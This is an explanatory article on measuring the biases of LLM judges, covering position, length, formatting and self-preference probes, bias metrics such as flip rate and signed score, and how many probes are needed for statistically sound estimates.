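# Measuring the biases of an LLM judge: how many test items are needed, and why some must stay private

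## Judges, biases and calibration sets

An LLM judge, also called a grader or autograder, is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of language models. An evaluator gives it a question, one or more answers and a prompt containing the criteria, and it returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. Changing the prompt can affect the verdicts as much as changing the model, so "judge" refers to the model together with its prompt and settings.

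*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common judging formats. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, and ten models make 45 pairs per question. Single-answer grading scales better, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may drift when the evaluator replaces the judge model. The format also affects which biases are possible. Answer order cannot bias a judge that sees only one answer at a time, but length and formatting still can.

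LLM judges were used early on to score benchmarks such as MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions from the 2023 study. GPT-4 scores each turn out of ten, and a model's result is the average of the 160 scores. Developers also use judges in training, where a new model learns from the judge's preferences; *FairJudge* (2026) lists this "preference-based alignment" beside evaluation as a standard purpose. A judge that rewards padding would then push the trained model towards padding. The other large use is in safety evaluations, which test whether a model could, for instance, assist with a cyberattack or evade human control. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in its post *LLM judges on trial* that grading is automated because human grading is slow and costly, and the number of evaluations keeps growing. RAND, the American research organisation, warns that judges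 disagree with experts particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields, where experts are hardest to replace. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check the grader for bias and validate its scores against human judgements.

### Bias and random error

Bias is a systematic shift in a judge's verdicts caused by an irrelevant feature. Random error is the part of its mistakes that has no consistent direction, so it can favor one answer on one question and the other on the next.

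Suppose models A and B are equally good, and A's answer is always shown first. Judge X has only random error and picks either answer with equal probability. Judge Y picks the first answer 60% of the time. Over 100 questions, A will usually win between 40 and 60 times with judge X and between 50 and 70 times with judge Y, so one run may not be enough to distinguish the judges. Over 10,000 questions, A wins about 50% of the time with judge X and about 60% with judge Y, give or take one percentage point. The extra questions average out the random error but not the bias, so they make A's false lead look more reliable. Showing B's answer first on half of the questions helps because both models then benefit equally from the bias.

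Real judges have both problems. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured the random part by running the same comparisons ten times with the judge's version fixed and its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output, at zero. About 2.9% of one judge's verdicts still flipped, and the rate was the same whichever answer came first.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. The order of two answers never affects their quality, but clear formatting can help a reader. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had two people compare 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold) and one in plain prose. The two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people, but the gap is wide enough to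 suggest that most of the judges' preference for markdown is bias.

### The order-swap test of 2023

Systematic work on these biases goes back to the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge should pick the same answer both times or call a tie both times.

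| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The missing few per cent are verdicts in the wrong format. Random error alone would have split the changed verdicts about evenly between first and second. GPT-4's split of 30 to 5 points to a real lean, and the other two judges' splits are even more lopsided. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and its remaining preference moved to the second answer, so part of its original lean was apparently a preference for the label "Assistant A".

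The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it kept its verdict in 98.8% of cases. These figures are now out of date. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in five judges from 2026. However, models judging legal arguments in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) still reversed 11% to 58% of their results.

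A flip is also a sign that the original verdict was unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference verdicts. They matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, but only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, on pairs where it flipped.

### What a bias profile looks like

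A bias profile lists the bias estimates for one judge. The table below is an invented example, with each row based on 200 probes. A probe is a test item in which one irrelevant feature varies while the quality of the answers is meant to stay the same. The signed bias score is the share of verdicts for the favoured feature minus the share against it, so it ranges from -1 to +1. Ties count for neither side.

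| Bias type (invented data) | Verdicts for / against / tie | Signed bias score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: first answer | 74 / 62 / 64 | +0.06 | -0.05 to +0.17 |
| Length: longer answer | 104 / 44 / 52 | +0.30 | +0.19 to +0.41 |
| Formatting: markdown | 132 / 28 / 40 | +0.52 | +0.42 to +0.62 |
| Authorship: judge's own model family | 50 / 70 / 80 | -0.10 | -0.21 to +0.01 |

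This imaginary judge clearly favours markdown and longer answers. The intervals for position and authorship include zero, so the data are consistent with a small bias or none. If the negative estimate in the last row held up, it would mean the judge marks down answers from its own model family.

Published profiles can look much like this. On 50 purpose-built pairs per bias type, Soumik measured a formatting score of +0.76 and a length score of +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 for formatting but -0.12 for length, a slight preference for the shorter answer, and GPT-4o was close to neutral on both. (The paper's list of claims describes the length scores as negative for every judge, which its results contradict.) Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step before its verdict lowered its formatting score from +0.68 to +0.49, so a profile describes only one model with one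 prompt. A profile can also have many more than four rows. CALM, the framework in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), covers twelve bias types.

### Constructed probes and human-labelled items

A calibration set is the set of items on which an evaluator measures a judge. There are two kinds, and using the same name for both causes a fair amount of confusion.

The builder of a constructed probe knows the right answer in advance. To test for position bias, Soumik put the same text in both slots, so any verdict other than a tie was an error. For the MT-Bench study, researchers built length probes from 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then pasted the rephrased list in front of the original. The padded answer was no better, yet GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 91.3% of cases, against 8.7% for GPT-4. Because only one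 thing changed, the evaluator knows what caused the error, but can learn little from such items about how often it happens in ordinary use. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on judges in biomedicine, makes a similar point about machine-generated examples and their labels: they can be useful even if they are not an unbiased sample of natural errors or a definitive measure of human opinion.

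Human-labelled items are outputs that people have also graded, so they show how often the judge is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses "calibration" in this sense and derives from such a set the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If people mark 60 of 100 answers correct and 40 incorrect, and the judge accepts 54 of the 60 and rejects 30 of the 40, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 75%.

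A single overall agreement figure can hide a bad judge. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the human graders 90% of the time but has a specificity of zero. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google raises this problem in its guidance on auditing judges and recommends agreement measures that correct for chance.

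Human labels also show a judge's errors without showing their cause. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, more than the 81% on which the experts agreed with each other. Yet the same judge changed about a third of its verdicts in the order-swap test. The 85% leaves out ties, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, so an evaluator who had only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a position bias. With ties included, agreement was 66%, against 63% between humans.

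### Twenty probes and two hundred

If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time over all the questions anyone might put to it, and never declares a tie, its true signed bias score is +0.20. An evaluator who tests this judge on 20 probes will most likely see it pick the first answer 12 times, but another 20 probes could easily give 9 or 15. This variation, which comes only from the choice of probes, is called sampling error.

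A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for how often the judge prefers the first answer. Over many repeated samples, 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. If the judge picks the first answer in 12 out of 20 comparisons, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the judge might have no bias, a severe bias towards the first answer, or even a slight lean towards the second. With 120 out of 200, the share is still 60%, but the interval shrinks to between 53% and 67%, which excludes an even split.

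Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a bias of a given size when the bias exists. Under the usual 5% standard, a judge tested on 20 probes must favour one position at least 15 times for the result to be significant. If the judge favours that position 60% of the time in the long run, the test has a power of 13%. With 200 probes, the threshold is 115 and the power rises to about 79%.

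The minimum detectable effect is the smallest bias that the test would find 80% of the time. With 20 probes, the judge would have to pick the first answer on 80% of all questions for the test to find the bias that often. With 200, it would have to do so on about 60%. Finding no significant bias on 20 probes is therefore only weak evidence of its absence, since the judge could still have a bias that would decide many close comparisons.

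Tests this small do get published. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the majority preference went to the first-presented answer on 21 of 29 questions for GPT-4o-mini, which is statistically significant, and on 17 of 29 for GPT-4.1-mini, which is not. The paper treats this as evidence that the two judges differ, but a gap of four questions out of 29 is too small to establish that. The 95% interval around GPT-4.1-mini's 17 out of 29 runs from about 41% to 74%, which includes GPT-4o-mini's 72%.

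### Private and held out

A test set is private if neither the judge's developers nor the public can read its items. The main reason to keep items private is contamination, which occurs when test items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data and can make the model look better than it is. In July 2026 the US standards institute NIST launched an evaluation programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, scores vision-language models on datasets their developers cannot access.

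Probes are held out as long as nobody has used them or their results to choose or tune the judge, its prompt or its corrections. Probes that developers may inspect and tune on are development probes.

A set can be private without being held out, or the reverse. Suppose a team sends ten versions of a judge prompt to an outside evaluator, who runs each on a private set and returns only the scores. If the team keeps the version with the lowest bias, the set is no longer held out, even though nobody on the team has read a single probe, because the winning score is partly due to luck on those items. Another team might settle its prompt first and then run it once on a published set. The probes are held out for that prompt, but they were never private, and the underlying model may have been trained on them. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own tests, whose items are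 all public.

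## From a probe to a bias estimate

A probe starts as an ordinary test item, called the seed, which consists of a question and one or two answers. The evaluator changes one feature that should not matter, runs the judge on the item with and without the change, and records both verdicts. Counting those verdicts over many probes gives the bias estimate. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to be sure that only one feature changed and to decide what a changed verdict means.

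### A position probe and a length probe

For a position probe, the evaluator picks a question with two answers of similar quality. Suppose the question is why the sea has tides. Answer P is "The Moon's gravity raises two bulges of water, and the Earth turns beneath them." Answer Q is "As the Earth turns, it passes through two bulges that the Moon's gravity raises in the sea." The evaluator gives the judge a prompt with P first, then the same prompt with Q first. Both times the judge replies that the first answer is better.

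The judge gave the same reply in both runs, but because the order of the answers was swapped, it chose P in one run and Q in the other. The evaluator therefore codes each verdict both by slot and by answer. This probe counts as two verdicts for the first position when coded by slot, and as a flip when coded by answer.

Close pairs like this one are the most sensitive to order. When one answer is clearly better, swapping the two rarely changes the verdict, as in GPT-4's 2023 comparisons of GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. An estimate from close pairs is therefore a poor guide to how often order decides an ordinary comparison.

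For a length probe, the seed needs only one answer. If the question is whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the short answer is "Yes, because the air pressure is lower there." A padded version that adds no facts is "Yes, it does. The air pressure on a mountain is lower than it is further down, and this lower air pressure is the reason why the water boils at a lower temperature." The evaluator can show the judge both versions side by side, and the right verdict is a tie. Alternatively, the judge can compare first the short version and then the padded one with the same third answer, and the verdict should stay the same. The side-by-side design gives the judge little besides length on which to base a preference. The before-and-after design is closer to ordinary use, where a judge rarely sees two versions of one answer.

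The coding can go wrong here too. For the 50 length pairs in Soumik's controlled set, a model rewrote each answer to make it longer, and the rewrite always went in the first slot. In 16 pairs, the rewrite was shorter than the original, but an early analysis counted every verdict for the first slot as a verdict for the longer answer. Under that coding, a judge that always chose the longer answer would score +0.36 instead of +1. The corrected scores count verdicts for the answer that was actually longer.

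### Flip rate and signed bias score

The two basic measures are:

flip rate = probes on which the verdict changed ÷ all probes

signed bias score = (verdicts for the feature − verdicts against it) ÷ all verdicts

In a position test, both numbers come from the same verdicts, but they can differ widely. The table shows results for two imaginary judges on 100 probes, each run in both orders, with no ties.

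| Outcome (invented data) | Judge R | Judge S |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| First slot both times | 21 | 40 |
| Second slot both times | 19 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Signed bias score | +0.02 | +0.40 |

On each of the 60 stable probes, the winning answer is in the first slot once and in the second slot once, so these verdicts cancel out. Judge R's other 40 probes add 42 verdicts for the first slot and 38 for the second, which brings the totals to 102 and 98 and gives a signed score of +0.02. Judge S flips just as often, but always towards the first slot. A model whose answers always came first would gain a lot from judge S and almost nothing from judge R, although R's individual verdicts are no more trustworthy.

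A score near zero can also be the average of strong preferences in opposite directions. GPT-4o's overall formatting score in Soumik's study was only +0.10, but its scores by topic ranged from +0.40 for factual questions and +0.35 for mathematics to -0.15 for coding and -0.45 for creative writing. Each topic score comes from just ten pairs, each judged in both orders, so these figures are rough. Still, an evaluator who used GPT-4o to grade only stories would be wrong to rely on the overall score.

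### Robustness rate

CALM, the framework of 2024 in *Justice or Prejudice?*, uses the before-and-after design. A language model edits one of the answers or adds something to the judge's instructions, for example by lengthening the weaker answer or giving an answer a fake citation. The sets hold between 150 and 500 items per bias type, with 439 for position and 500 for length. For most types, CALM reports a robustness rate:

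robustness rate = probes with the same verdict before and after the change ÷ all probes

The robustness rate is one minus the flip rate, so it also does not show which way the verdicts moved. Among the six judges tested at the time, ChatGPT kept its verdict on 56.6% of position probes and Claude-3.5 on 83.2%. Lengthening the weaker answer changed fewer verdicts, with robustness rates from 88.4% to 97.7%.

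### Bias Sensitivity Rate

JudgeBiasBench, a newer benchmark from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, also covers twelve bias types but takes the right answer into account. Its designers object that earlier work mixed up bias with plain mistakes. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, whatever the answer's style. Their measure therefore leaves out every item that the judge got wrong to begin with:

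Bias Sensitivity Rate = probes with a correct verdict before the change and a wrong one after it ÷ probes with a correct verdict before the change

For each bias type, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people have marked the better answer. For the seven stylistic types, which include length and formatting, a model rewrote both answers so that the better one lost the feature and the worse one gained it. A judge that follows the feature therefore picks the worse answer. For position bias, they swapped the order of the answers, and for bandwagon bias they inserted a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the rewritten pairs and removed those where it disagreed with the human label. That left 291 pairs for length and between 295 and 397 for each of the other rewritten or relabelled types. All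 500 pairs remained for the types whose tests left the answers unchanged.

The filter relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is itself biased toward long answers (+0.40 on Soumik's probes). Some of the 209 discarded length pairs were probably bad items, but others may have been good probes that the filter rejected because of this bias. If so, the remaining pairs are easier than the original sample, and the length rates are too low.

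Eighteen judges took the test, among them general chat models, models fine-tuned for judging, and reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. Their overall rates ran from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a fine-tuned judge. On length, the range was 11.2% to 73.8%. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to these rates. Two reward models that both got about 83% of the original pairs right had overall rates of 11.4% and 23.3%. (Zhou and colleagues also used similar items to train judges against bias.)

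Since only probes with a correct first verdict count, a weak judge leaves fewer usable probes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs, while JudgeLM-7B, a small fine-tuned judge, was right on 2,406. On the length set, this leaves roughly 258 usable probes for Claude and 154 for JudgeLM, so the estimate of JudgeLM's bias is less precise.

Counting only correct first verdicts does not remove random error, either. Imagine a judge that tosses a coin on every pair. It has no bias at all, but half of its lucky correct verdicts turn wrong on the next toss, so its Bias Sensitivity Rate is 50%. Flips in the other direction expose the problem, because a coin-tosser turns as many wrong verdicts right as right verdicts wrong. Zhou and colleagues report both counts:

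| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Bias Sensitivity Rate | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 763 | 279 | 31.6% | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 11.4% | 1.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts moved overwhelmingly in the direction of the bias. For the Skywork reward model in the last row, the two counts are too close for the difference to be statistically significant. It changed its verdict on almost 18% of the 3,004 pairs it judged but lost only 1.5 points of accuracy. This is the same pattern as judge R's, here in real data, and the 11.4% alone would be misleading.

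The position version of the measure can also miss a bias towards the second answer. The better answer always comes first in the original prompt, and the swap moves it to second place. A judge with a strong bias towards the second position gets many of the original items wrong, so those items are dropped. On the remaining items, the swap moves the better answer into the position the judge favours, so the judge would look robust. The signed score would show the bias directly.

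### Reruns of the same prompt

A judge also changes some verdicts when the prompt stays the same, so every flip rate includes some random error. Running the unchanged prompt a second time and counting the flips measures this error. In CALM, the judge sees both the altered prompt and an exact repeat of the original after its first verdict. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same on the repeat. If the alteration has no effect, the robustness rate and the consistency rate should be about equal.

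For GPT-4-Turbo, the figures in *Justice or Prejudice?* look like this:

| Change to the prompt | Same verdict after the change | Same verdict on a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known model names on the answers | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Claimed identity of the author, such as "female" | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Fake citation | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| Swapped order | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 63.8% | 85.6% |
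| Longer version of the weaker answer | 91.5% | 99.0% |
| Emotional tone | 65.3% | 99.0% |

About 14% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed in the model-name test, but just as many changed on a plain rerun (last column), so there is no sign that the names had any effect. When the order was swapped, 18.2% of verdicts changed, against 14.4% on a rerun, which leaves less than four points attributable to position bias.

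The baseline can even reverse a ranking. The robustness rate is higher for length (91.5%) than for model names (85.8%), but the length probes used factual questions with a clear gap in quality between the answers, and the judge's verdicts on those almost never changed in a rerun. Nearly all of the 8.5% of verdicts that changed in the length probes are therefore evidence of bias.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives only a rough estimate, because an item that would have flipped by chance can also flip because of the feature. The baseline also applies only to the items and settings used to measure it. These judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of randomness. Even at temperature zero, the judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* changed about 2.9% of its verdicts. Random flips are less of a problem for the signed score, because they make it noisier but do not push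 it in one direction.

### Identical answers

The simplest way to be sure that two answers are equally good is to use the same text twice, as Soumik did. All five judges had position scores of at most 0.04 on the 50 pairs. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) examined this test more closely in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current that light sensors give off even in the dark. They had two Qwen models judge duplicated answers for 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, under both a neutral and a strict prompt. None of the four combinations of model and prompt produced a false preference. With 102 items, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%.

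A judge that declares every comparison a tie would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues also had the judges compare a good answer with a worse one. Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on identical answers under either the neutral or the strict prompt. But it picked the good answer 82.4% of the time with the neutral prompt and only 58.8% with the strict one, mainly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons.

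Tests that use identical text can also miss position bias. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text. It then judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements, in both orders, and chose the same slot both times for 58 of them. Presumably the model can spot a duplicate and call a tie without weighing the answers as it usually does. The sample was small and artificial, with only ten underlying tasks, but 58 out of 60 is hard to attribute to chance.

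Soumik's conclusion that position bias is now negligible therefore looks too strong. On real MT-Bench pairs in the same study, GPT-4o called 14 ties out of 400 when it judged each pair in one order. When it judged both orders and Soumik counted disagreements between them as ties, the number rose to 83. Some of that increase is random error, and the disagreements may not favour either position. But the identical pairs could not have revealed them, so an evaluator also needs close pairs with different wording.

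Blank answers can also distort a bias estimate. Llama-3.1-8B output a preference on all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only answers. Pooling these with the 40 ordinary pairs gives a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate on the ordinary pairs alone was zero. Usami and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of pairs separately.

### Added length that adds content

Padding an answer without improving it is difficult. The expanded answers in Soumik's set averaged 178 words against 64 for the originals. The model that wrote them was told to elaborate without adding new facts, but elaboration can still make an explanation clearer. If a judge prefers the longer version for that reason, the probe counts a preference for quality as bias. Llama 3.3-70B had the highest length score, at +0.44, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its score from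 -0.04 to +0.26, possibly because it then credited the longer answers for being thorough.

To separate length from content, Soumik added 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better. For each pair, a program cut a full answer from about 485 words to about 182, and the judge chose between the two versions. Damaging a good answer on purpose is generally useful because the evaluator knows which version is better without paying anyone to label it. All five judges passed, choosing the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

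That result is less informative for the judges with high length scores, because a judge that chose by length alone would also pick the complete answer every time. The test does help with Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured the shorter answer when the extra text was padding but chose the longer one when it was complete. A simple preference for longer or shorter answers can't explain both results. For the other judges, a more informative probe compares a short good answer with a long bad one, as in JudgeBiasBench.

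### Formatting and the length of the string

Formatting probes leave the words unchanged, but the effect of a markdown symbol can still depend on the text around it. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, showed judges the same correct answer with and without a bullet mark in front and asked which version was more faithful to the source. The measured preference changed with answer length, and in one case it reversed. A bullet is more noticeable before a three-word fragment than before a paragraph, so a single formatting score for answers of mixed lengths may describe neither short nor long answers well. Reporting separate scores for short and long answers would show the difference.

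The order of the answers can also distort the estimate. Soumik's original 50 formatting pairs always put the markdown version first, so a judge that preferred the first slot would have appeared to prefer markdown. The revised set adds a copy of every pair in the reverse order, and the published scores average the two. After that correction, four of the five judges still scored between +0.40 and +0.76.

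Identity probes have a similar weakness. JudgeBiasBench puts a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer and checks whether the judge still prefers that answer. The sentence is odd in front of a calculation, whether or not the judge is biased against women. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be a reaction to an irrelevant opening. Repeating the test with a neutral opening of the same length would show how many.

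### Displayed author and true author

Self-preference is especially hard to isolate because a judge's own answers differ from other models' answers in quality and style as well as authorship. CALM divides the score a judge gives its own answers by the score other judges give the same answers, and reports how far the ratio is from one. By this measure, ChatGPT had an error of 8.9%. But the averages in *Justice or Prejudice?* show that ChatGPT scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, at 5.21 against 5.72. The formula discards the direction of the difference, and it also cannot distinguish a judge that favours itself from one that scores everybody generously.

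*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the problem. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Since every model picked from the same ready-made sentences, none could recognise its own prose.

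When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's selections highly too. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. They also left out two judges whose ratings fell on just two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 when those two judges were included. A second analysis of all ten, which allowed the effect to differ between judges, also found no significant self-preference.

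The second experiment varied the displayed author independently of the true one. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge then scored every selection three times under each of two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model". Scores averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores with the first label.

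So the label alone made a difference of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The true author made no difference in this second experiment, but that is weaker evidence because the matching had already removed any gap that the judge showed in the blind test. Lists of story elements also can't reveal whether a judge favors its own writing style. A bias profile should therefore measure the effects of the label and the true author separately, with one set of probes that varies the label on a fixed answer and another that hides the author and controls for quality. If an evaluation never shows the judge who wrote an answer, only the second set matters.

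### Broken probes

Sometimes the probe is defective. Ballı built a set of Turkish questions, each with a correct answer and a false one written by a model, and asked three judges to pick the correct one. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right on only 64% of 500 items, compared with 96% on a similar English set. A length limit meant for the judges' one-word replies had also applied to the model writing the false answers, and had cut them off after a few words. Raising the limit eliminated the 32-point gap. Before the error was found, the gap had also appeared in a first run of 50 items, and an experiment with false answers from a different model had seemed to explain it.

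The larger sample had made the wrong result look more certain. Reading the answers exposed the fault, and Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each source before calculating anything. Items made by a fixed rule allow a simpler check. In a test of 50 sentences, a program that was supposed to replace the first number in each was deliberately set to skip 20 of them. Comparing every sentence with its original caught all 20 at no cost. A word count would have caught the 16 "expansions" in Soumik's set that came out shorter. Neither check shows whether padding has made an answer more helpful, so somebody still has to read it.

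## How many probes one bias type needs

The number of probes needed depends on how the evaluator will use the estimate. A few dozen may be enough to screen out judges with a severe bias. Reporting the size of a bias takes a few hundred, and claiming that any bias is too small to matter often takes more.

The table below gives one example of each decision. A probe counts as directional if the judge favours one side overall. On a length probe, this means the judge picks the long or the short version instead of calling a tie. On a position probe run in both orders, it means the judge picks the same slot both times.

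| Decision | Example | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a large bias | Signed bias of +0.20, with 40% of probes directional | 77 |
| Measure the size of a bias | Flip rate near 20%, to within ±5 points | 246 |
| Show that a bias is negligible | Signed bias within ±0.05, with 20% of probes directional and a true bias of zero | 686 |
| Compare two judges | Flip rates of 20% and 10% on the same probes | 108 to 202 |

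Except in the second row, using the listed number of probes gives an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion. All the numbers assume that the evaluator tests only one bias type and that the probes are independent. Ten rewordings of one question therefore do not count as ten independent probes.

### The precision of a flip rate

A probe either flips or it does not. If the true flip rate is p, a single probe has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n probes divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the 95% interval is roughly:

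measured rate ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true rate is 20%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points with 50 probes, ±5.5 with 200 and ±3.5 with 500. Halving the interval takes four times as many probes, so going from 200 to 500 only reduces the margin by 2 points.

To plan a set, the evaluator can turn the formula round. For an interval of ±h:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ h²

Measuring a flip rate near 20% to within ±5 points takes 246 probes, and measuring it to within ±2 points takes 1,537. An evaluator who can't predict the rate should assume 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there, and would then need 385 probes for ±5 points.

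Subtracting a rerun baseline makes the estimate less precise, since the baseline has its own sampling error. Suppose 20% of verdicts flip after a swap and 5% flip on a plain rerun. If the two kinds of flips occur independently, the difference has about 30% more variance than the swap rate alone, so the same precision takes about 30% more probes. Some probes are probably prone to both kinds of flips, which would reduce the number of extra probes needed.

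The formula fails when no verdicts flip. With zero flips in 50 probes, it gives an interval of 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. It is better to find the highest true rate that would still produce no flips reasonably often. If the true rate is p, the chance of no flips in 50 probes is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when p is 5.8%, so a judge that flips on about one probe in 17 still has a 5% chance of showing no flips.

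For larger sets, this limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. Showing that the flip rate is below 2% takes 149 probes if none flip, or 236 if one does. Many judges could not pass this test even if they were unbiased, because random error alone flips more than 2% of their verdicts.

### The power to detect a signed bias

To detect a lean, the evaluator needs the signed bias score, which is the average of the probe scores. A probe scores +1 if the judge favours the feature, −1 if the judge goes against it and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of probes that score +1 or −1, and let s be the true signed bias. If the judge favours the first slot on 15% of probes and the second slot on 5%, then d is 0.20 and s is +0.10.

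McNemar's test, the standard test for paired verdicts like these, checks whether the directional probes split more unevenly than coin tosses would. It ignores the other probes. If there is no bias, the measured score has a standard error of √(d ÷ n), so a result is significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The true bias has to be somewhat larger than that threshold, or the test would miss it about half the time. For 80% power, it must lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold. The standard error here is √((d − s²) ÷ n), because a real bias makes the scores slightly less variable. Putting the two parts together and solving for n gives:

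n = (1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − s²))² ÷ s²

For d = 0.20 and s = 0.10, the terms in the bracket are 0.877 and 0.367. The square of their sum is 1.546, and dividing that by s² = 0.01 gives about 155 probes. Halving the bias to 0.05 again roughly quadruples the number, to about 626.

| Share of directional probes | Bias of 0.20 | Bias of 0.10 | Bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 155 | 626 |
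| 40% | 77 | 312 | 1,254 |
| 100% | 194 | 783 | 3,138 |

It may seem odd that a judge with more directional verdicts needs more probes. But a bias of 0.10 means a split of 15 to 5 per hundred probes in the first row and 55 to 45 in the last, and 15 to 5 looks much less like coin-tossing. (The 37 in the first row is the least reliable figure, since it rests on only seven or eight directional probes, all pointing the same way.)

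With 50 probes, 20% of them directional, the approximate formula gives about 35% power to detect a bias of 0.10. The exact version of McNemar's test, which uses coin-toss probabilities, has about 24% power. The mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, has about 33%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends mid-p for paired yes-or-no data. In simulations with 20 to 100 items, the false-alarm rate was 1% for the exact test and 1.9% for mid-p, both well below the allowed 5%. Power was 28% for the exact test and 33% for mid-p, so the exact test's extra caution brings little benefit.

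Low power also tends to inflate estimates of the biases that a small set detects. Fifty probes at this rate yield about ten directional verdicts, which must split at least 9 to 1 to be significant. A 9-to-1 split gives an estimate of +0.16, so an evaluator who reports the bias only when it is significant will usually overstate a true value of 0.10.

The directional share is rarely known before the run. One solution is to run a first batch of about 50 probes, count the directional verdicts without looking at which side they favour, and put their share of the batch into the formula. This does not bias the test, because with an unbiased judge the number of directional verdicts does not help predict how they will split between the two sides.

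### Showing that a bias is negligible

Suppose that on 50 probes a judge gives six directional verdicts for the first slot and four for the second. The estimated bias is +0.04, which is far from statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a bias of +0.14.

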